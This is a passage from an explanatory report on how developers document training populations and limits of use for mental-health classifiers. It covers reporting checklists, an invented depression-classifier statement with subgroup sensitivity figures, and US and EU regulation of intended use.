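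A commercial developer could follow the model card format and still tell the general practice too little about the training population. Mitchell and colleagues ask for details of the test data but accept a minimal description of the training data if developers can't provide the same detail. They also say that a card need not reveal proprietary methods. Alderman and colleagues recognise that commercial interests can conflict with disclosure, but they argue that a summary of the data is valuable even when the developer can't share the data.

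### Reporting a study and judging whether it applies

Most evidence about medical classifiers reaches clinics through published studies. The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, by Gary Collins and colleagues, is a checklist of what such a study should report. A handful of its 27 main items would cover most of the practice's questions. Under these items, researchers should describe the target population, where the model fits into patients' care, and whether the data came from primary care, hospitals or the general population. If the outcome depends on judgement, they should give the qualifications and demographic characteristics of the people who judged it. When they test an existing model, they should show how the new patients differ from the original ones in their characteristics and outcomes. They should also report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups.

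A study can report all of this faithfully and still be poorly done or involve the wrong patients for the reader's purpose. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging both problems. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. The reader also rates applicability, meaning how well the participants, inputs and outcome match the reader's own intended use.

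The general practice might find no fault with the specialist clinic's test and still record a high concern about applicability, because the participants were referred patients. One of the questions about inputs, whether each would be available when staff want the prediction, is easy to overlook. For example, a classifier that needs an entire counselling session as input can't warn the counsellor during the session.

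Collins and colleagues did not consider large language models when they wrote the checklist, although they think many of its principles apply to them. For a general chatbot, the item on training data would usually be the hardest to fill in.

### A worked limits-of-use statement

The following statement is invented. It concerns a classifier that flags possible depression in English-language counselling chats.

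| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To flag clients who may have major depression, so that a counsellor can offer them a diagnostic interview. |
| Users | Counsellors who have had training in what the flags mean. |
| Ages | 18 to 64. |
| Country and period | Great Britain, one national chat service, 2022 to 2024. |
| Language and dialect | British English. Do not score a chat in which the client wrote fewer than 100 words. |
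| Counselling style | Live text chats with person-centred counsellors, who follow the client's lead and have no fixed questions. The classifier uses only the client's messages. |
| Labels | For training, a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more on the day of the chat. For testing, a diagnostic interview within seven days, by clinicians who had seen neither the chat nor the score. |
| Test sample and threshold | 2,000 randomly chosen clients, of whom 400 (20%) were depressed. The classifier flags scores of 0.40 or more. |
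| Not tested | Clients under 18 or over 64; women who were pregnant or had recently given birth; writers of Indian, Nigerian or other non-British English; clients using translation software; cognitive behavioural therapy and motivational interviewing. Do not use for any of these. |
| Uses ruled out | Concluding that a client is not depressed; assessing suicide risk; rating counsellors; scoring emails, forum posts or transcripts of speech. |
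| Use at another service | First run the classifier without showing staff the scores, and interview randomly chosen clients until 100 turn out to be depressed. Do not switch it on unless it flagged at least 79 of the 100. Repeat after any change to the classifier or the chat software. |

The results by group would follow, with 95% intervals from the Wilson formula given earlier:

| Group | Depressed clients, flagged / all | Sensitivity | Specificity |
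|---|---|---|---|
| All | 320 / 400 | 0.80 (0.76–0.84) | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) |
| Women | 211 / 260 | 0.81 (0.76–0.85) | 0.85 (0.82–0.87) |
| Men | 109 / 140 | 0.78 (0.70–0.84) | 0.86 (0.83–0.89) |
| Aged 18–29 | 151 / 180 | 0.84 (0.78–0.89) | 0.84 (0.81–0.87) |
| Aged 30–49 | 128 / 160 | 0.80 (0.73–0.85) | 0.85 (0.82–0.88) |
| Aged 50–64 | 41 / 60 | 0.68 (0.56–0.79) | 0.88 (0.83–0.91) |
| First language English | 289 / 352 | 0.82 (0.78–0.86) | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) |
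| Another first language | 31 / 48 | 0.65 (0.50–0.77) | 0.85 (0.79–0.89) |

The classifier's overall sensitivity is 0.80, but its sensitivity is much lower for clients whose first language is not English. It missed 17 of the 48 depressed clients in this group, and the interval means it could plausibly miss half. The group barely affects the overall figure because it makes up only 12% of the depressed clients. The developer has not excluded these clients, because a correct flag is as useful to them as to anyone else. But the missed cases are a good reason for the rule against treating the absence of a flag as reassurance.

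If developers report the prevalence in the test, another service can work out what share of its own flags would be correct. In the test, 320 of 560 flags were correct, a positive predictive value of 57%. At a chat service where 5% of clients are depressed, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 22%.

The requirement is 79 out of 100 because that result puts the lower end of the interval for sensitivity at 0.70. This is demanding, since a service would need to interview about 500 clients to find 100 who are depressed at a prevalence of 20%, and about 2,000 at 5%. A small service could not do this alone, but it would at least know that it was using the classifier without the evidence its developer considers necessary.

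The general practice from the earlier examples could quickly reject this classifier because the practice's consultations are spoken and many of its patients are over 64.

### Vague limits and checkable ones

Developers should define each limit of use by something staff can observe, and state what to do when staff observe it. The warning "may not generalise to other populations" applies to every model, and nobody can tell from it when a use exceeds the limit.

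| Vague | Checkable |
|---|---|
| May not generalise to other age groups. | Not tested on clients under 18; do not use. |
| Performance may vary with language background. | Missed 17 of 48 depressed clients whose first language was not English. |
| Works best with sufficient text. | Do not score a chat in which the client wrote fewer than 100 words. |
| Users should validate locally. | Do not switch on unless it flagged at least 79 of 100 depressed clients in a local test. |

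Mitchell and colleagues give a good example of a limit on use: "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). Software could enforce that limit even if nobody had read the model card.

"Not tested" and "tested and found worse" call for different responses. A youth service that reads "not tested on clients under 18" knows that it would have to test the classifier on that group itself. If the developer had tested teenagers and found a sensitivity of 0.45, the service could skip that testing, or ask for a model trained on younger people.

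*AI Data Development* (2025), a scorecard for documentation, gives a dataset 1 point for a clearly stated purpose, 0 for a vague one and −1 for none. This ranking is reasonable for purposes, since even a vague purpose narrows the intended use a little. The same scale would be too generous for limits on use, because a vague limit gives a clinic no more guidance than silence and lets the developer say afterwards that there was a warning.

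### How complete the documents are in practice

Reporting was poor before the current guidelines. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* cites numerous reviews showing that studies of prediction models often left out key information, including the target population. Moons and colleagues report that later reviews consistently found that most studies of AI-based models were poorly reported and conducted. Alderman and colleagues describe a similar lack of openness about who is represented in health datasets for several diseases.

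The review by Bleuze described earlier gives the most relevant figures:

| Information | Studies reporting it, of 201 |
|---|---|
| Number of texts | 172 (85.6%) |
| Number of people | 79 (39.3%) |
| Any demographic information | 43 (21.4%) |
| Age | 35 (17.4%) |
| Sex or gender | 32 (15.9%) |
| Race, ethnicity or cultural background | 11 (5.5%) |
| Use of a standard psychiatric tool or classification for the label | 64 (31.8%) |

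Studies were four times as likely to report how many texts they used as to report anything about who wrote them. About half of the studies with English data did not name the language, compared with 14% of those with Chinese data, presumably because researchers regard English as the default. Many studies proposed no concrete use for their model, and 57 offered only the general hope of detecting mental illness early, so readers cannot tell which patients fall outside the intended use.

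Some of these omissions reflect gaps in the data rather than careless writing. Two-thirds of the studies used social media posts, which usually come without the user's age or sex. Researchers who use a public dataset may also assume that readers will look up its description elsewhere. But they could still state that the ages are unknown, and Alderman and colleagues argue that readers should treat missing information as a limitation in itself.

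The review covers studies up to 2024, so it can't show whether the newer guidelines have helped. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a scoring system for comparing the completeness of model reporting across fields, which should make any improvement easier to measure.

A complete document helps only if someone reads it and acts on it. Bleuze's review offers no evidence on whether people do, because none of the systems it covered was in routine mental-health care, as far as Bleuze could tell. Collins and colleagues expect clinicians to check a study's details before buying or using a model, and to understand its target population better as a result, but they present this as a potential benefit rather than a measured one. A simple, direct test would be to give clinic managers either a vague or a checkable statement about a model that is wrong for their patients, and count how many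 reject the model.

### Is it only a formality?

A developer can complete every item on a checklist without learning anything or changing the model. Gebru and colleagues foresaw this and worded their questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They oppose automating the answers because the main benefit for creators is having to think about their choices. They also concede that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. Alderman and colleagues hope for "culture change rather than checklists".

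Developers who intend to document their data may still not manage it, because the checklists tend to grow. The TRIPOD checklist had 22 items in 2015 and now has 27, divided into 52 parts. When Alderman and colleagues put their draft recommendations to an online panel, no item drew enough opposition to be dropped in any of the three rounds. They acknowledge that respondents may have accepted most items because they were tired. Approving an item takes panel members little effort, but a small research team then has to find time to answer it. Alderman and colleagues want funders to pay for that time.

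Some entries in a developer's documentation can be tested and shown to be wrong. If a developer reports a sensitivity of 0.80 for people aged 30 to 49, a clinic with enough patients can test that figure and hold the developer to it, which it can't do with a paragraph on the importance of diversity. A page of checkable statements is probably more useful to a clinic than a full set of answers to 52 items, though researchers reviewing the evidence will need the longer version.

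### Privacy

Detailed records of who is in a dataset can identify people. Mandal and colleagues warn that even anonymised text, audio and video carry this risk, especially when combined. Most of the clinical mental-health datasets they reviewed are private for such reasons. Alderman and colleagues note that data on sexual orientation could expose someone to imprisonment or execution in some countries.

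However, a limits-of-use statement needs only totals. The general practice needs to know that 60 of the depressed clients in the test were aged 50 to 64, but it doesn't need their individual records. Alderman and colleagues recommend totals wherever individual data would put people at risk. The developer or a trusted third party still has to hold the individual data to calculate results by group. That requires secure storage and controlled access, but it doesn't justify leaving the groups out.

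Even aggregate results can identify people in very small groups. If a table reports results for three depressed clients from one minority, colleagues or relatives might recognise them. Withholding such a result loses little information, because if the classifier flagged two of the three, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 0.21 to 0.94. The developer should then list the group as not tested, so that readers don't assume the classifier works for it.

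### Differences hidden within groups

Results for broad groups can hide failures in the subgroups where they overlap. Suppose a classifier is tested on four subgroups of 100 people with depression, and it flags 90 of the younger women, 70 of the older women, 70 of the younger men and 90 of the older men. Its sensitivity is 0.80 for women, men, younger people and older people, so a table with only those four rows would show no difference in sensitivity.

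Mitchell and colleagues want developers to report results for combinations of characteristics, such as race and gender, as well as for each one separately. To show why, they cite a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of not hiring Black women. The court rejected the claim because the company employed many women and many Black people, but the women were White secretaries and the Black employees were men who worked in the factories.

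Categories can also be too broad. In the invented statement, "another first language" groups a Polish engineer who has lived in Britain for twenty years with a student who arrived from Vietnam last month. Coutts and colleagues had to combine all non-White patients in their schizophrenia study because there were too few. Alderman and colleagues ask developers to explain any such merging and to look for poor performance outside the groups chosen in advance, for instance by using an algorithm to cluster similar patients. The method of Modenesi and colleagues, described earlier, works similarly.

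Finer groups contain fewer people, which makes their results less certain and their members easier to identify. Dividing the 48 depressed clients with another first language by sex and the three age bands would leave an average of eight in each group. The developer could not reliably estimate sensitivity from eight people, and someone at the chat service might well recognise one of them.

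## What can keep a model within its intended use?

A classifier computes a score for any input in the right format. If a youth service gives the invented chat classifier a 15-year-old's messages, the software returns a score that looks no different from an adult's, even though the developer's statement excludes anyone under 18. The statement is in a separate file from the model, and the person running the model may never have seen it.

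People use classifiers outside their intended use for ordinary reasons. A counsellor might find a classifier's flags useful for adults and try them on a teenager, or a manager might buy the software for one clinic and extend it to three. Developers and buyers can make this harder, but no restriction prevents it completely.

### Licence terms

A licence can forbid using a model on minors or outside a named site, and can let the developer end the agreement after a breach. But often only the purchasing department reads the terms, and the counsellor who uses the model may not know about the limits. The developer usually learns of a breach only if someone complains, and has little commercial reason to look for customers who use the product more widely than the licence allows.

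Licences are weakest for models that anyone can download. BLOOM, an open language model that an international research group released in 2022, has a licence that forbids using it to give medical advice or interpret medical results. Nothing technical stops a user from doing either, and the group can't see what people do with their copies. The terms still have some effect, because a hospital with lawyers will probably avoid a model if the licence forbids the use it has planned.

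### Controlled access to weights

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model on any patient and remove any restrictions the developer built into the surrounding software. A developer can prevent this by keeping the weights on its own server. A medical practice then sends each record over the internet and receives a score, and the developer can log the requests and close the practice's account.

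Running the model on the developer's server requires sending patients' words outside the practice, which a crisis line or psychiatric clinic may refuse to allow. If the practice removes dates of birth to protect privacy, the developer can't distinguish teenagers from adults, so it can't check that the model is being used on the intended age group. The developer can also replace the model overnight, and the practice's local test then no longer applies to the model it is using.

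### Checks before a score appears

Software can compare a patient's age, language and site with the stated limits and withhold the score if one of them doesn't fit. This works even if the staff have forgotten the limits, but only for things that someone has recorded. The limits in the invented statement differ a great deal in this respect:

| Limit | Can software check it? | How the check can fail |
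|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 64 | Yes, if the record has a date of birth | The client gives a false age |
| At least 100 words | Yes | The client pastes in someone else's text |
| British English | Partly | The detector recognises English but not the variety |
| Not pregnant, no recent birth | Only if someone recorded it | Nobody asked |
| Person-centred counselling | Only by registering each service | A counsellor changes style |
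| No rating of counsellors | No | A manager counts each counsellor's flags |

Staff can also bypass a check. A counsellor who wants a score for a 17-year-old can enter an earlier year of birth, which leaves a false age in the record. Language checks also make mistakes. In the study by Ali and colleagues, posts that mixed English with another language got past Twitter's detector.

### Refusal on unfamiliar input

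A system can also refuse to score records that are unlike the training data, for example by using the autoencoder described earlier. This may exclude unsuitable patients whom nobody thought to rule out, but it also excludes many whom the model could have scored accurately.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are unlike the training population, and the filter refuses 60% of them and 5% of the others. It would refuse 30 of the 50 and about 48 of the other 950, and it would still score 20 patients it should have refused. Most refusals would be unnecessary, and staff who notice this may start overriding all of them.

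### Contracts that require local validation

A contract can require the software to stay off until it has passed a local test. A developer that controls the server can enforce this by withholding the model's scores until it receives the test results.

Small sites are the main difficulty. The general practice would have to interview more than 3,000 patients to run the test in the invented statement on 100 depressed people. A contract could instead require the model to flag 16 of 20 depressed people, but this smaller test would often be wrong. A model with a true sensitivity of 0.80 would fail it 37% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 0.65 would pass it 12% of the time.

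The contract also has to cover updates to the model. If it requires only one test before the first use, the developer can later supply a different model without breaching the contract.

### Intended use in American law

In the United States, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA, which regulates devices, judges intent mainly by the manufacturer's claims and the product's design. A manufacturer that needs FDA permission to sell a device must state an intended use, and the agency reviews the evidence for that use. If the FDA had cleared the specialist clinic's classifier for adults referred to psychiatrists, the developer could not simply advertise it for screening in general practice.

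Device law mainly restricts what companies sell, and doctors have far more freedom. Congress has barred the FDA from limiting a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device on a patient for any condition, so a doctor may use a classifier meant for adults on a 16-year-old. A hospital may forbid this, and the doctor may have to defend it in a malpractice case. This freedom makes sense because doctors who treat children often have only products tested on adults.

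Much mental-health software never goes through FDA review. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status tracker published by an app company, reports that the FDA's policy on general wellness products, revised in January 2026, lets an app claim to help with stress, but a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder makes the app a device. Whether a program is subject to device review can therefore depend on how its maker describes it, although people with anxiety disorders may use it either way. A general chatbot is also usually exempt from device review if its maker makes no medical claims, even if many users ask it about depression.

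Congress also excluded some software that supports health professionals' decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendation independently. A version of the clinic's classifier that used only the intake form and showed which answers had led to a flag might qualify, but one that measured pauses in speech probably would not.

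### What the FDA has said since November 2025

On 6 November 2025, an FDA advisory committee met to discuss generative AI for mental health. Michelle Tarver, who heads the agency's device centre, told the committee that the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none of which used generative AI for a mental-health condition. By September 2026 the list had grown to 1,614, and Moen found that it still included no such device. The FDA had cleared four digital treatments for psychiatric conditions since 2024, none of which used generative AI. One, Motivista, treats the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation, "as an adjunct to clinician-managed outpatient care".

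Moen reports that nothing public followed the meeting. The FDA's agenda includes guidance on the clinical evidence for digital mental-health treatments, but without a publication date. The agency did issue a discussion paper in August on generative AI devices in general, with questions about risk, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026).

An FDA discussion paper on generative AI medical devices proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The agency is also considering whether to require some devices to demonstrate competence in their intended clinical tasks, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). Such a test would help against dataset bias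 only if its cases resembled the patients doctors later use the device on. The FDA received hundreds of comments on the paper, Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, but a discussion paper creates no obligations.

### The 31 source attributes

Hospitals had another source of information about predictive tools, including those the FDA does not review. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies software for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to the National Law Review.

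From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give its users 31 "source attributes". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists several, including the tool's developer and funder, its intended use, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of its training and test data. Users had to be able to open a plain-language description from within the software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) also lists known risks, validation, performance and monitoring plans among the attributes. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

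This is much of what the general practice wanted to know about the clinic's classifier. But the rule did not prohibit use outside the stated scope, and it probably would not have covered a classifier that a practice bought separately from its record system.

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, along with the source attributes and the related risk management. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation* reports that ONC proposed dropping the attributes because they had no demonstrated clinical utility and because the White House wanted less regulation of AI. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on 26 October 2026. It removes only 14 criteria and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still ends the requirements for source attributes and risk management, effective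 28 December 2026.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also held that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. In the rule itself, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC expects that developers will have more time for their customers' needs and that lower barriers will bring more competition and choice.

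Pennic (2026) reports that ONC's final HTI-5 rule will save an estimated $1.55 billion in health IT compliance costs. That figure covers the whole rule, so it does not show how much the source attributes cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health-record software, broadly welcomed the rule but did not single out the attributes.

Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments on the attributes opposed removing them. Some commenters argued that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software, rather than clinicians at the bedside. Those staff could use the descriptions to decide whether to buy a tool, and later to compare its performance with the developer's claims. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in their purchase agreements, request them again with every update, and monitor the tools themselves.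 BHM Healthcare Solutions' *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Deregulate Health IT* had already warned that the proposal would shift accountability to the organisations that use the algorithms.

The agency's point about clinicians does not answer this objection, because a document that clinicians don't open while working can still help a purchasing committee. But the critics have not shown that committees with access to the attributes chose better tools, and the requirement will have lasted less than two years.

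The critics have a stronger case about the protection that remains for the many decision-support tools outside FDA review, which is the rule against discrimination. It applies to organisations that receive federal health funds, such as hospitals, but not to developers as such. These organisations must make reasonable efforts to find out whether a tool uses inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A hospital can hardly do this without information from the developer. A large hospital system can require that information in a contract, but a rural hospital with 905 patients to test on, like the smallest one studied by Brown and colleagues, has much less bargaining power.

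Nonalgorithmic gives an example of what a powerful buyer can find out. In the first three months of a six-state Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors. The problems included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the approval rate to 84%. The AI may only have referred the additional 22% for review, so the increase does not prove that it was wrong about them, but nobody could have raised the question without the records.

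### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 10 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The developer must also take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. A depression classifier could fall short on any of these if its training data came from another country, from counselling chats instead of consultations, from people who talk about distress differently, or from a clinic that confirms suspected cases instead of screening everyone.

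This duty applies only as far as the intended purpose requires. The specialist clinic's developer could comply by collecting data from general practices or, much more cheaply, by declaring that the classifier is only for specialist clinics.

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which the system could cause harm. Where appropriate, they must also include performance for specific groups and information about the training data. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to follow these instructions and make sure that the input data it controls suit the intended purpose. A European clinic will therefore have its own legal duty to respect the limits in the instructions, unlike an American doctor under device law.

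A health AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to be a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under medical-device law. This generally includes software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the depression classifier would be covered. The second is to have a use the Act names, such as emergency triage of patients or public authorities' decisions on who is entitled to healthcare services. A wellness app with no medical purpose would usually be in neither group.

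### When the European duties apply

No developer has to meet these requirements yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for emergency triage and the other named uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Until then, developers of medical software must still comply with the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which requires the instructions to specify the intended purpose and the patient groups.

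One reason for the delay was that developers lacked technical standards to follow. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the original Act overregulates, that the changes are mostly cosmetic, and that the EU has only given itself more time.

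The new deadlines also come with an exemption for older products. If a developer lawfully sells even one unit of a system before its deadline, it can go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. This gives developers a reason not to correct dataset bias, because retraining an old classifier on a wider population may require a full assessment that they would avoid by leaving it unchanged.

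Most of these duties may stop applying to medical devices. The 2026 regulation already moved machinery out of the Act's main regime and into rules for its own sector. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), from a German association of testing organisations, warns that a separate reform of medical-device law could do the same for medical AI. The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal for that reform, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. If medical devices were moved in the same way, Articles 10 and 13 would no longer apply to them directly, and the protection would depend on how much of the articles' content legislators wrote into device law.

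One of the 2026 changes should make bias easier to find. Developers of high-risk systems may already process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when other data are not enough, under strict safeguards. The new regulation extends this permission to the organisations that use the systems. A clinic could then check whether a classifier misses more cases in one ethnic group, but it would have to delete the data once it had corrected the bias.

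### The cost of leaving people out

Every restriction described so far protects people from a model that may not work for them, but also leaves them without the model. The people missing from the training data are often those the health system already serves badly, and a developer who simply excludes them has no reason to collect data on them.

Supporters of restriction reply that an untested model can do active harm. A doctor who sees no flag from the model may stop looking for depression. Developers also have less reason to pay for tests on everyone if they can sell to everyone without them. Supporters of access point out that an untested model may still work, and that the alternative is ordinary care, which misses many cases. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers, warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools, and expects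 generative AI to expand care in underserved communities. This is a general argument about regulation, and the Chamber offers no evidence on untested groups.

How the practice uses the model matters as much as how accurate it is. Suppose 1,000 patients belong to an untested group and 30 of them are depressed. General practitioners identify about 47% of depressed patients and wrongly suspect depression in about 19% of the others, according to the figures cited earlier. Suppose also that the model wrongly flags 10% of non-depressed patients in this group, and that its mistakes are independent of the doctors'. The table shows how many of the 30 depressed patients the practice would find:

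| Model's sensitivity in this group | Doctors alone | Doctors and model together | Model instead of doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 14 | 24 | 18 |
| 0.30 | 14 | 19 | 9 |

Ten patients would miss a diagnosis if a model with a sensitivity of 0.60 were withheld, and five would if doctors relied entirely on a model with a sensitivity of 0.30. Adding either model to the doctors' own judgement finds more cases, but it also leads them to suspect depression wrongly in about 79 more people. That is about 8 false alarms per additional case with the better model and 17 with the worse one. Doctors who would accept nine per additional case, as in the earlier example, should want the better model and refuse the worse one, but they don't know which one they have until someone tests it on this group.

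### Using a model while gathering evidence

The practice has options between full use and a ban. It can run the model on the excluded group without showing doctors the scores, which keeps wrong scores from affecting care but gives patients no benefit during the test. It can also allow supervised use, in which doctors see the flags and follow up each one with an interview. They draw no conclusions from the absence of a flag, so they continue to look for depression as they did before, and they also interview a random sample of unflagged patients.

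Even a little evidence would help with the choice in the table. If the practice found all 30 depressed patients and the model had flagged 18, the 95% interval for the model's sensitivity would be 0.42 to 0.75, which is wide but excludes 0.30. Several practices could reach 30 patients sooner by pooling their results. Supervised use also needs an end date, or a practice can call its use provisional for years without interviewing anyone.

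The FDA's TEMPO pilot for digital health devices applies a similar idea. It began accepting statements of interest in January 2026, and one of its four clinical areas is depression and anxiety. Moen reports that the devices must be intended for use alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. A developer can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, such as authorisation before sale, while it collects data on how patients do. The objection to such schemes is that patients bear the risk before anyone knows how large it is. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a company blog post, criticises the federal government for letting medical AI reach patients before it has been shown to be safe.

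RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic hospitals build and use themselves. These models would still be regulated, but not as commercial devices. Such hospitals can often train and test a model on their own patients, which reduces the mismatch between the training data and the people the model is used on, though small groups of patients may still be missing from the data.

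If a test has shown that a model works badly for a group, there is less reason to use it provisionally for that group. The practice can withhold the score, but it should offer those patients another way to the same care, such as a questionnaire followed by an interview. This matters most when a score decides who gets help, as in the care-management programmes that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because patients without a score have no chance of being selected automatically.
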